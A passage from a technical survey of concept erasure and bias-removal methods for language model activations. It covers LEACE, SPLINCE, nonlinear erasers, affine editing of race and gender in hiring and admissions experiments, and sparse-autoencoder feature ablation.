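The researchers also used LEACE to erase part of speech from every layer of larger models, working from the first layer to the last and fitting each edit to activations that already reflected the earlier edits. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An orthogonal method that also achieves linear guardedness raised it to 3.24, and deleting random directions left it at 0.69. Some of the rise may come from losing part of speech itself, but the much higher figure for the orthogonal method reflects damage to other information. However, LEACE can lengthen activations, and at certain layers of some models they grew uncontrollably until the researchers mixed in some of the orthogonal projection.

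### What nonlinear predictors can still read

Most layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so linear guardedness at one layer does not prevent later layers from reading the variable. Belrose and colleagues argue that linear guardedness may often be enough in practice, because networks seem to encode many features in linear subspaces.

However, a nonlinear classifier can still recover a great deal of information about the erased variable. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the activations of four image models, for 85 pairs of facial attributes. On new images, linear classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, and small neural networks 0.86 to 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example with the attribute above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The linear scores are slightly above chance because LEACE equalises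 the means exactly only on the data used to fit it. These classifiers were trained to find the attribute, and a model's own later layers may not recover it.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) showed that a linear output layer can recover an erased variable. Suppose one group's activations lie around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other's around (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so linear guardedness holds. A classifier with one class for each corner can use the linear scores x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The highest score identifies the corner, and each corner belongs to only one group. A language model's output layer also compares linear scores, one for each possible next token.

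Ravfogel and colleagues proved that when there are only two classes, the prediction cannot reveal the variable, assuming for simplicity that the predicted probability takes only two values. A screener that compares the scores for "Yes" and "No" is therefore less likely to reveal the variable than a model that writes a free-form assessment, provided the erasure happens just before the final linear step.

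### Nonlinear erasers

To stop every predictor, an eraser must make the activations statistically independent of the variable, so that each group has the same distribution and not just the same mean. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that earlier methods, including several nonlinear ones, did not achieve this. They tested the methods on BERT's activations for the biographies and for two collections of tweets labelled with race. Nonlinear classifiers still predicted gender or race with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier eraser was applied.

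Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between the activations and the unwanted variable. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between many nonlinear functions of the activations and many nonlinear functions of the variable. With suitable functions, it is zero only if the activations and the variable are independent. The networks are also trained to keep the HSIC between the new activations and the original ones high. If task labels are available, Obliviator can preserve the activations' dependence on those too. In Akbari and colleagues' tests, it brought the accuracy of nonlinear classifiers at predicting the unwanted variable close to chance.

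Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress and reconstruct data. An encoder turns the activation x into a vector z = e(x), and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the true value c of the unwanted variable. The training loss is

‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ × HSIC(z, c), averaged over the data.

Since the decoder receives c separately, z doesn't need to contain c, and the second term penalises z if it does. The reconstruction term rewards z for keeping everything else. The table gives the results for the biographies. In each row, the two erasers leave gender about equally readable.

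| Activations from | Accuracy for gender after erasure | Accuracy for profession, autoencoder | Accuracy for profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

The higher figures for Obliviator generally come from versions that used profession labels, which the autoencoder did not use. The advantage is large, but Simai and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and the result in the LLaMA row is some way from full erasure. They prove that the autoencoder removes only the variable under three conditions: reconstruction is perfect, z is exactly independent of c, and c is unrelated to all other information in the activation. Training does not guarantee the first two conditions, and real data often violate the third.

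When Akbari and colleagues erased gender from DeepSeek's activations using profession labels, they could still predict profession almost as accurately. They suggest that the trade-off between erasure and usefulness may come from how a model mixes the two variables, not from a real-world link between them. This can be only part of the explanation, because gender and profession are associated in the biographies. A classifier that identified every profession correctly would therefore reveal something about gender, which is impossible if the activations are independent of gender. In their experiment with tweets, erasing race reduced accuracy more when race was more strongly tied to sentiment in the data.

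*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026), a third method from that year, uses a separate invertible map for each group. It repeatedly rotates the activations and reshapes each coordinate until every group follows the same bell-shaped distribution. Because each map is invertible, no other information is lost in principle. But choosing the map requires knowing the group, so the method first predicts the group from the activation. In hiring, that would mean inferring each applicant's race in order to remove it. Saillenfest shows that mistakes in this prediction keep the groups' distributions from matching fully, and such mistakes are unavoidable where the groups overlap.

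All three methods produce vectors unlike those the language model's next layer normally receives. One can still train a new classifier on these vectors, as in the experiments on biographies, but to continue running the original model, one has to map them back, for example by giving the autoencoder's decoder the same value of c for every input. When Simai and colleagues reduced toxicity in generated text, they found that replacing whole activations with the decoder's output could let reconstruction errors build up from token to token. They instead added only the difference between a "non-toxic" and a "toxic" reconstruction to the original activation, which steers the model without erasing the variable.

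### Keeping information that the task needs

LEACE makes the smallest edit that erases a variable z, regardless of what other information it removes. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which removes the representation's covariance with z, as LEACE does (PΣxz = 0), and also keeps its covariance with a chosen variable y unchanged (PΣxy = Σxy). Among the edits that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE chooses the one with the smallest average squared change.

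In the two-entry example, suppose the covariance between the entries and the applicant's fit for the job points along (1, 1). LEACE would change this covariance to (0.5, 1), weakening the link between the first entry and fit. SPLINCE must send (1, 0) to zero and leave (1, 1) unchanged, so it maps each point (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). For example, (2, 1) becomes (1, 1). The average squared change is 1, compared with 0.75 for LEACE. If the two covariances pointed in the same direction, no linear edit could satisfy both conditions.

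Holstege and colleagues tested this on the last layer of Llama models with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had two scores, one for how strongly stereotype links it to men and one for how strongly the word's meaning does, as with "waiter" and "waitress". The table gives the factor by which a one-point rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no effect.

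| Edit | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Meaning, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Meaning, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Orthogonal projection | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three edits nearly removed the effect of stereotype, and SPLINCE preserved more of the effect of meaning than the other two. But in Llama 2, SPLINCE raised the effect of meaning well above its original level, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve behaviour. SPLINCE also sometimes fails in middle layers, where its larger changes can distort the activations.

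SPLINCE helps only if the layers after the edit stay fixed or are retrained with a penalty on large weights. Holstege and colleagues proved that a linear classifier retrained without such a penalty makes the same predictions after any projection that deletes the same directions, because its weights can adjust to compensate for any other differences between the projections. People who edit language models usually leave the later layers unchanged, so the choice of projection matters.

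### Leakage among people with the same qualifications

Erasing a variable by equalising group means across a whole population can make it easier to read among people who are alike in the respect that matters for the task. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, 80% of applicants in A and 20% in B are qualified, and a linear score is 1 for qualified applicants and 0 for the rest. The score reveals group membership only through qualification, but its averages are 0.8 and 0.2, so linear guardedness fails. An eraser could equalise the averages by lowering every score in A by 0.3 and raising every score in B by 0.3. Qualified applicants would then score 0.7 in A and 1.3 in B. Anyone who knew that an applicant was qualified could read the group from the score, and qualified applicants in A would be at a disadvantage.

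He and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. If the task label and the unwanted variable are associated, activations can satisfy linear guardedness both overall and within each task class only if they lose all linear information about the task. SPLINCE preserves that information, so it can't satisfy both.

Counterfactual pairs avoid the association between race and qualifications, because each résumé appears once with each kind of name. An eraser fitted to these pairs removes the effect of the name, but the two groups' mean activations can still differ among real applicants whose qualifications differ. LEACE also deletes only one direction for a two-valued variable. Even without the association, race can therefore stay linearly readable among qualified applicants and among unqualified applicants if it lies along a different direction within each group.

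He and colleagues measured the problem on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the unwanted variable was whether the image showed a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE passed two common checks. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and the best attack on the activations alone scored 0.804, less than the 0.886 from guessing based on the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube with a score of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. Erasure also lowered a linear classifier's score for the diagnosis itself from 0.907 to 0.731.

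Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, computes the covariance between the features and the unwanted variable within each task class and deletes the resulting directions. It requires both labels during fitting, but not when applied. The score for the diagnosis recovered to 0.865, but among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was still about as detectable as after LEACE (0.767). Most of the remaining leakage is nonlinear, since a linear attacker scored only 0.606 after LEACE and 0.624 after the new method. On the facial attributes, the new method helped mainly where the two attributes were strongly associated. He and colleagues tested only image models, but their proof applies to the activations of any network.

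Perfect nonlinear erasure would not resolve the conflict either. If activations are independent of race but still carry information about a qualification associated with race, they must reveal something about race to a predictor that is also given the qualification. Obliviator, the autoencoder and *MUtE* are all designed to produce independence across the whole population, and He and colleagues do not provide a nonlinear eraser that works within task classes.

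## Setting race and gender to a neutral value in hiring and admissions decisions

After an edit removes a variable, the model's later layers still use whatever value the edit leaves behind. Researchers studying hiring and admissions decisions have therefore tried giving every applicant the same neutral value for race or gender. Two studies from 2025 found that this can reduce bias where instructions not to discriminate fail. They reached opposite conclusions about whether an edit fitted to one kind of prompt works on another.

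### Why zero is not neutral

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is the applicant's position along a race direction, which is 3 for one group and 1 for the other. The second is the applicant's fit for the job, from 0 to 5. The model outputs Yes if the two entries add up to more than 5, so applicants in the first group need a fit above 2, and those in the second need a fit above 4.

Setting the first entry to the midpoint, 2, gives everyone the same threshold of 3. Setting it to zero also treats the groups alike, but it raises the threshold to 5, which no applicant exceeds, so the model rejects everyone. Zero lies outside both groups' range of values, and the later layers were not trained on it.

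Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, explain why this can happen in real models. Typical activations are often far from zero, and the usual level of most behaviours in a network is not "none". Their alternative, affine concept editing, moves an activation to a chosen position relative to known examples. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the mean activations of two groups and r = r⁺ − r⁻, an activation v becomes

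v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(r⁻) + αr,

where proj(x) = r(r·x)/(r·r) is the part of x that lies along r. The formula deletes the activation's own position along r, puts it at the position of the second group's mean, and then moves it a fraction α of the way to the first group's. With α = 0 everyone gets the second group's value, with α = 1 the first group's, and with α = ½ the midpoint. In the example, r = (2, 0), so an applicant at (3, 4) moves to (3, 4) − (3, 0) + (1, 0) + (1, 0) = (2, 4).

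Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so it doesn't remove the difference between the groups. Adding −0.5 to the first entry moves the groups from 3 and 1 to 2.5 and 0.5, which are still 2 apart. Steering also requires choosing a strength. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) steers along the difference between activations on an input and on its counterfactual. It tests a range of strengths because making the model fairer also makes it somewhat less accurate.

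When race occupies a subspace instead of a single direction, one can replace the part of the activation inside the subspace with an average:

h′ = P⊥h + Ph̄,

where h̄ is the mean activation over a set of applicants, and P and P⊥ keep the parts inside and outside the subspace, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). For one direction and two groups of equal size, this is the same as moving everyone to the midpoint. If 90% of applicants are at 3 and 10% are at 1, however, the average is 2.8, and the threshold for fit becomes 2.2 instead of 3. Both choices remove the difference between the groups, but they admit different numbers of people.

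### Racial bias in two small models

Nguyen and Tan tested averaging on invented applicants. Each admissions prompt named one of 20 universities and gave the applicant's name, grade average, number of student clubs and number of strong recommendation letters. Each hiring prompt named one of 40 jobs and gave the applicant's name, years of experience, degree and number of referrals. A model had to answer Yes or No to each prompt. The names came from four lists of 100, one each for White, Black, Latino and Asian applicants. The researchers drew the qualifications at random, so race was unrelated to merit.

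The two models were Gemma 2B, from Google, and LLaMA 3.2 3B, from Meta. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names, and hired 69.5% and 62% respectively. LLaMA, by contrast, hired 83% of applicants with Asian names and only 50% of those with White names. These rates aren't estimates of how biased the models are in general, because the researchers looked for prompts that produced a bias they could study.

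Nguyen and Tan's measure, BiasScore, uses the model's four decisions on each set of qualifications, one for each race, with Yes as 1 and No as 0. It is the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged over all sets of qualifications and multiplied by 100. A two-to-two split contributes 50 to the average and a three-to-one split 43.3. Gemma's score of 13.54 in admissions therefore means that between 27% and 31% of the sets of qualifications got different answers under different names. A model that rejects everyone gets the best possible score, 0, so they also report the change in the average acceptance rate.

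The first attempt to reduce bias added a sentence to the prompt. Telling Gemma not to discriminate by race, gender or religion raised its BiasScore in admissions from 13.54 to 19.60 and cut its acceptance rate from 55% to 30%. Adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised the score to 23.07. In hiring, the same two instructions raised it from 8.55 to more than 20. Telling Gemma that fairness is "very important", or disavowing affirmative action in the prompt, made it reject everyone or nearly everyone. LLaMA mostly did the opposite, accepting almost all applicants. The extra sentence apparently made these small models stricter or more lenient in general.

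### Averaging within the race subspace

Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the models represented race. DAS swapped part of the model's activations from one applicant, the source, into another, the target. The correct answer after the swap was the decision the model itself made when given the target's qualifications with the source's name. Because the two applicants had different qualifications, the swap had to transfer the effect of the name without the source's grades or experience.

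In Gemma, the swap worked best at the last token of the prompt. For admissions, its accuracy there rose from chance at the first layer to about 54% at layer 5 and 85% at layer 10. For hiring, it reached 84% at layer 12. Accuracy at the last token of the name never exceeded 66%, perhaps because names of different lengths misaligned the source and target tokens. LLaMA's best accuracy was only 72% to 74%.

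The subspaces were large, spanning 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of LLaMA's 3,072. Smaller subspaces interfered less with other information but needed more training examples. The table shows the results of editing Gemma's activation at the last token in the best layer, with changes in acceptance in percentage points.

| Edit | BiasScore, admissions | Change in acceptance | BiasScore, hiring | Change in acceptance |
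|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | – | 8.55 | – |
| Average within the race subspace | 5.75 | +5.0 | 5.31 | +2.3 |
| Set the race subspace to zero | 2.60 | +7.6 | 0.00 | −64.4 (rejects everyone) |
| Average the whole activation | 11.94 | −0.8 | 29.30 | −23.8 |
| Set a random 500-dimensional subspace to zero | 0.00 | −55.4 (rejects everyone) | 0.00 | −64.4 (rejects everyone) |

Averaging reduced the BiasScore by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring, with little change in how many applicants Gemma accepted. Setting the same subspace to zero worked better in admissions but made the model useless in hiring. Zeroing a random subspace of the same size made the model useless in both tasks, so deleting a quarter of the dimensions risks making the model useless whatever they contain. The table doesn't include averaging within a random subspace, which would show how much of the improvement comes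 from finding the right subspace.

Some of the remaining bias cancels out across applicants. After averaging, Gemma hired between 66% and 67.5% of each group, but a BiasScore of 5.31 means the name still changed the answer for more than a tenth of the sets of qualifications. In admissions, the order of the groups reversed, with White applicants now the least likely to get in (57.5%) and Black applicants the most likely (62.75%).

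The edit also does not change the earlier tokens, including the name, so later layers can still use information from them. This may be why averaging the whole activation at the last token did not make the decisions identical, even though it should make all applicants in a batch identical at that point.

Results for LLaMA were worse. Averaging lowered its BiasScore in admissions from 14.20 to 9.58, but in hiring it raised the score from 26.79 to 37.84 and reversed the bias, so that the model hired 84.5% of White applicants and 20% of Asian ones. Nguyen and Tan attribute the worse results to LLaMA's weaker representation of race.

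### Using the subspace on other prompts

Nguyen and Tan then used the race subspace trained on Gemma's admissions decisions in three new settings. One was the hiring task. Another presented the applicant's profile as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, and a third stated the applicant's race outright and gave no name. They also ran each test in reverse. Each cell below gives the BiasScore, with the change in the acceptance rate in brackets.

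| Trained on → used on | No edit | Average within the race subspace | Zero a random subspace | Average the whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions → hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4.3) | 3.95 (+5.7) | 20.67 (−38.1) |
| Paragraph → list | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37.2) | 6.52 (+23.0) | 15.19 (−7.8) |
| Name → stated race | 22.32 | 4.83 (+20.5) | 23.03 (−5.3) | 5.05 (+16.2) |
| Hiring → admissions | 11.91 | 8.32 (+0.4) | 13.32 (−36.8) | 10.87 (+1.1) |
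| List → paragraph | 10.94 | 6.44 (+2.1) | 11.99 (−42.3) | 7.31 (+4.8) |
| Stated race → name | 12.04 | 4.41 (+12.4) | 17.36 (−9.9) | 20.71 (−37.2) |

The first row is weak evidence that the race subspace itself carried over, although Nguyen and Tan count it as a success. Their edit beat zeroing a random subspace by only 1.3 points, and the measurements are noisy. The unedited model's score for ordinary admissions prompts varies between 10.9 and 13.5 across their tables.

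The edit failed most clearly in the transfer from the paragraph prompt to the list prompt, where it lowered the BiasScore only because Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%. The transfer from list to paragraph reduced bias without this drop, which the researchers call puzzling. The two prompts also differed in their instructions. The paragraph prompt included an instruction to be very selective because the university accepted only 1% of applicants, while the list prompt gave a rate of 20% and an instruction to consider carefully. The test therefore can't show that bullet points alone changed how the model represents race.

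When race was stated explicitly, Gemma admitted only 19% of White applicants, compared with 57% to 71% of applicants in the other groups. Averaging within the subspace raised the White rate to 69% and removed most of the disparity. Nguyen and Tan don't count this as transfer because averaging the whole activation did almost as well, which suggests that any averaging at that layer easily removes the bias.

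None of the transfer tests on LLaMA gave a useful result. When the researchers applied its admissions subspace to hiring, for example, the model accepted everyone.

### Anti-bias instructions in realistic prompts

Two months later, Karvonen and Marks published *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, which used larger models and real documents. They varied the name and pronouns on 111 résumés from people in information technology to suggest that the candidate was a Black or White man or woman, then asked the models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to several paragraphs on equal opportunity.

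These instructions appeared to work in a bare prompt. Interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in the four open models, averaged over the instructions. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap grew to almost 12 points in favour of Black candidates in Mistral Small 24B, and to between 6 and 9 points in three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

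Other changes to the prompt had hard-to-predict effects. Asking Gemini for a short explanation before its answer reduced its racial gap from about 8 points to almost zero, but the gap returned to about 7 points when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers searched the models' explanations in the biased conditions and found none that mentioned race or gender.

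An instruction that passes a simple test can therefore fail in use. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a similar failure with Japanese résumés. Telling five models to disregard gender did not reduce the preference for women in any of them. Deleting the name removed nearly all of that preference, so deletion is a strong and simple alternative wherever the name is the only clue.

### Moving every layer to the midpoint

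Karvonen and Marks applied affine concept editing to the four open models. They did not use the résumés to find the directions. Instead, they used a synthetic dataset of short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, in which names or explicit statements signalled race and gender. They repeated the following steps at each layer, for race and for gender:

1. Average the activations over all token positions for each group, giving means r⁺ and r⁻.
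2. Subtract one mean from the other, divide each entry of the result by that entry's standard deviation, and scale the vector to length 1. Call it u.
3. Compute the midpoint of the two groups along u, b = ½(r⁺·u + r⁻·u).
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace each activation v, at every token position, with v − (v·u − b)u.

The full edit subtracts the race and gender terms together, so it sets both variables exactly to their midpoints only if the two directions are at right angles.

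Dividing by the standard deviation gives less weight to entries that vary a lot, and it reduced the damage to general ability in the Gemma-3 models. However, the edit then does not fully erase race, even for linear predictors. For example, if the group means differ by (2, 1) and the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, the rescaled direction is (1, 2). Moving everyone to the midpoint along this direction still leaves the means differing by (1.2, −0.6), which a linear probe could use to predict race.

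The next table gives results for prompts with Meta's details, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap favours Black candidates. The last column is the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
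| Mistral Small 24B | +11.6 | −0.6 | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | +2.1 | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +3.8 | +0.5 | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +10.3 | +0.2 | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.71 |

When the company was General Motors and the instructions were to accept only the top 10%, the edit reduced racial gaps of 2.5 to 5.7 points to less than 1 point. The average gap remaining for race or gender was below 2.5 points in every scenario.

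That ceiling applies to averages over the four instructions, where gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B still accepted women 5.4 points more often than men, a net difference of 12 decisions out of 222 pairs. The edited Mistral favored White candidates by about 3 points under one instruction and Black candidates by 2 points under another. An employer would use a single prompt, so these figures are more relevant than the averages, although some of the variation is probably due to chance.

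The edit also reduced the gap between candidates when colleges, rather than names, signalled race. The researchers removed the names and added membership of an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the edit, they favoured the other candidates by 1.0 and 2.1 points respectively. The colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige, but directions found using a separate dataset about race would be unlikely to remove a preference based on prestige. The study did not test this by making edits along random directions.

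### Changes in how many people are accepted

A fair edit should change who gets an interview without making the model stricter or more lenient overall. Karvonen and Marks found that their edit changed acceptance rates by at most 1.8 percentage points in bare prompts, where the models showed little bias. The changes were larger in realistic prompts, and the researchers attribute them mainly to the correction of bias.

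This explanation doesn't fit Gemma-3 12B. Before the edit, it accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates. Removing only the racial preference should give both groups a rate between those figures, but the edited model accepted 67% of each. The edit must have changed something else that affects the decision. Mistral accepted 34% of White candidates and 46% of Black candidates before the edit, and about 33% of each after it. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the midpoint between two groups' activations may not produce a decision halfway between theirs.

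Gemma-3 was also the most sensitive to the choice of value. In early trials, setting the race and gender directions to zero worked in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations may be the cause. If activations along a direction are far from zero, setting them to zero is a large change even when the two groups' activations are close together.

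*Fairness Pruning* (2026) also uses a form of zeroing, switching off neurons that respond differently to different demographic terms. It scores neurons by the size of this difference but not its direction, and calls the result "a blind zeroing". It proposes instead scaling each neuron toward a neutral response, which would require examples that identify which prompt in each pair is biased.

### Why the two studies disagree about transfer

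Nguyen and Tan conclude that race representations are specific to the setting. Karvonen and Marks report that theirs generalise robustly, but the two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 2 and 3 billion parameters | 12 to 27 billion parameters |
| Place of the edit | Last token of one layer | Every token of every layer |
| Size of the edit | 500 or 1,000 dimensions for race | One direction each for race and gender, per layer |
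| Source of the subspace or direction | DAS on decisions in one task | Difference in means over varied synthetic scenarios |
| Neutral value | Average over a batch of applicants | Midpoint of two groups |
| Measure | BiasScore over four races | Gap between two groups' interview rates |
| What changed between fitting and testing | Task, prompt format, or names to stated race | Synthetic scenarios to real résumés, and names to colleges |

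Where the edit is made could matter a great deal. If a new prompt makes the model combine race with the rest of the application at a different layer, an edit at layer 11 may come too early or too late, whereas an edit at every layer and token would still include the right layer. Tripathy and Buckmann found that the layers where race affects decisions vary, at least between models. Mortgage decisions were most sensitive to a race vector in the middle layers of Gemma-3 but in later layers of Qwen2.5.

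The size of the subspace could also matter. A 500-dimensional subspace, trained on about 2,000 examples with a single template, may contain much besides race. In the list format, it might include some of the information about grades and recommendations, so averaging would make strong applicants look mediocre. That would explain why Gemma rejected nearly everyone in that format. A single direction can remove much less information, and averaging over many kinds of scenario should cancel details specific to one.

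Larger models may also represent race more uniformly across contexts. LLaMA's poor results are consistent with a weak representation transferring badly, but LLaMA was slightly larger than Gemma, so comparing these two small models does not support an effect of size.

The studies also disagree partly because they use different measures. BiasScore counts every change of answer between names, while opposite changes can cancel out in a gap between groups. When Nguyen and Tan applied the admissions subspace to hiring, the gap between White and Black applicants fell from 9.75 points to 0.75, which would count as a success by Karvonen and Marks's measure. The list experiment would also count as a success, because a 7-point gap in favour of White applicants became a 1.5-point gap in favour of Black ones, and the measure doesn't capture the collapse in acceptance. That collapse is a real difference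 between the studies, but only one of degree, given the 13.5-point shift in Gemma-3 12B.

No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations. An experiment could apply both edits to the same model and prompts, then change one aspect of an edit at a time, such as by restricting the midpoint edit to a single layer and token.

### Related evidence from 2026

Studies from 2026 have reused parts of these designs without repeating either removal experiment. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, gave Karvonen and Marks's 111 résumés to Gemma-2 2B and 9B and to Llama-3 8B, and found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups. The bias that Karvonen and Marks removed therefore depends on the model and the prompt, and anyone replicating the removal would first need to find a setting where the bias appears.

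Fuentes and Mueller studied a different variable, the model's estimate of a person's expertise. They computed its direction as the difference in mean activations between sentences in which a speaker claims long experience and sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Adding this vector raised Gemma-2 2B's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. Positions along the direction also varied with demographic details, even where the models' outputs showed no corresponding difference. Race could therefore affect a decision by changing the model's estimate of an applicant's expertise. Editing race after this step would not undo that effect, and neutralising the expertise direction instead would remove information that an employer needs.

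Neither removal study covers less obvious clues such as the languages, hobbies and volunteer work that *Small Changes, Big Impact* placed in anonymised résumés from Singapore. Gemini 3 Flash identified whether a candidate was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.97, which fell to 0.13 without the languages. A direction that separates Black from White names might miss most of the differences between these four groups. The midpoint between two means also would not work for four groups, which would need a neutral point in a subspace of up to three dimensions.

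## Removing individual features found by sparse autoencoders

Erasing gender or moving race to a neutral value requires a researcher to name the variable in advance and collect labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits activations into thousands of features without needing labels. A person can then look through the features that affect a decision and switch off any that shouldn't affect it. In principle, this could reveal an unwanted variable that nobody had thought to test for. The approach worked well on a simple classification task in 2024, but it has had small or inconsistent effects on demographic bias in models that generate text.

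### Splitting an activation into features

An SAE is a small network trained on a language model's activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a given layer. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the basic version as

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂,

where x is the activation, f is a list of feature values, x̂ is the reconstructed activation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce

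‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second pushes most feature values to zero, and in a typical SAE only 20 to 200 features are active at any one token. Each feature i has its own direction vᵢ, a column of W₂, so the activation becomes

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b₂ + ε,

where ε is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Ablating a feature means setting its value to zero. If ε stays in place, this is the same as subtracting fᵢvᵢ from the activation.

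Suppose one feature responds to female pronouns and has the direction (1, 0), and another responds to hospital work and has the direction (0.6, 0.8). At some token their values are 1 and 2, b₂ is zero and ε is (0, 0.1), so the activation is (2.2, 1.7). Ablating the pronoun feature gives (1.2, 1.7). Deleting the direction (1, 0) would give (0, 1.7), which also removes part of the hospital feature. Ablation is therefore more selective, provided the SAE has divided the activation correctly. Zero is also a more natural value for a feature than it was for a race direction, because most features are inactive on most inputs.

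### SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAEs to remove gender from a classifier that tells professors from nurses. It was a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and its input was short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could label every example correctly by gender alone. The researchers' method, SHIFT, has four steps:

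1. Estimate each feature's effect on the classifier. The effect is m(x with the feature at zero) − m(x), where m is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct profession. The researchers estimated the effects from gradients and kept 67 features with large effects, from SAEs at many places in the model.
2. Have a person inspect each feature. The researchers looked at the texts that activated it most and at the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote female-associated words.
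3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still ablated.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, accuracy for gender is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means the answer doesn't depend on gender. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest accuracy for profession.

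| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

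Concept bottleneck probing, the main competing method, trains a classifier using only an activation's similarity to each of a set of chosen concepts. SHIFT did better, and with retraining it matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining could have restored the reliance on gender, because gender still predicted every training label. It didn't, which suggests that the ablation had removed most of the gender information the classifier could use. The researchers gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

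The second step depends on describing features correctly, and a description can be wrong for the texts being studied. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, examined a feature whose public description was "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In hospital notes, it responded to mentions of heart valve replacements. Someone who relied on the public description could easily delete the feature from a medical classifier as irrelevant.

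### Spurious correlation removal

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality, now called spurious correlation removal. One version replaces the human with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rates how strongly each feature relates to gender and to profession. A faster version trains a probe for gender and ranks features by

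(d · P) × (mean value for one gender − mean value for the other),

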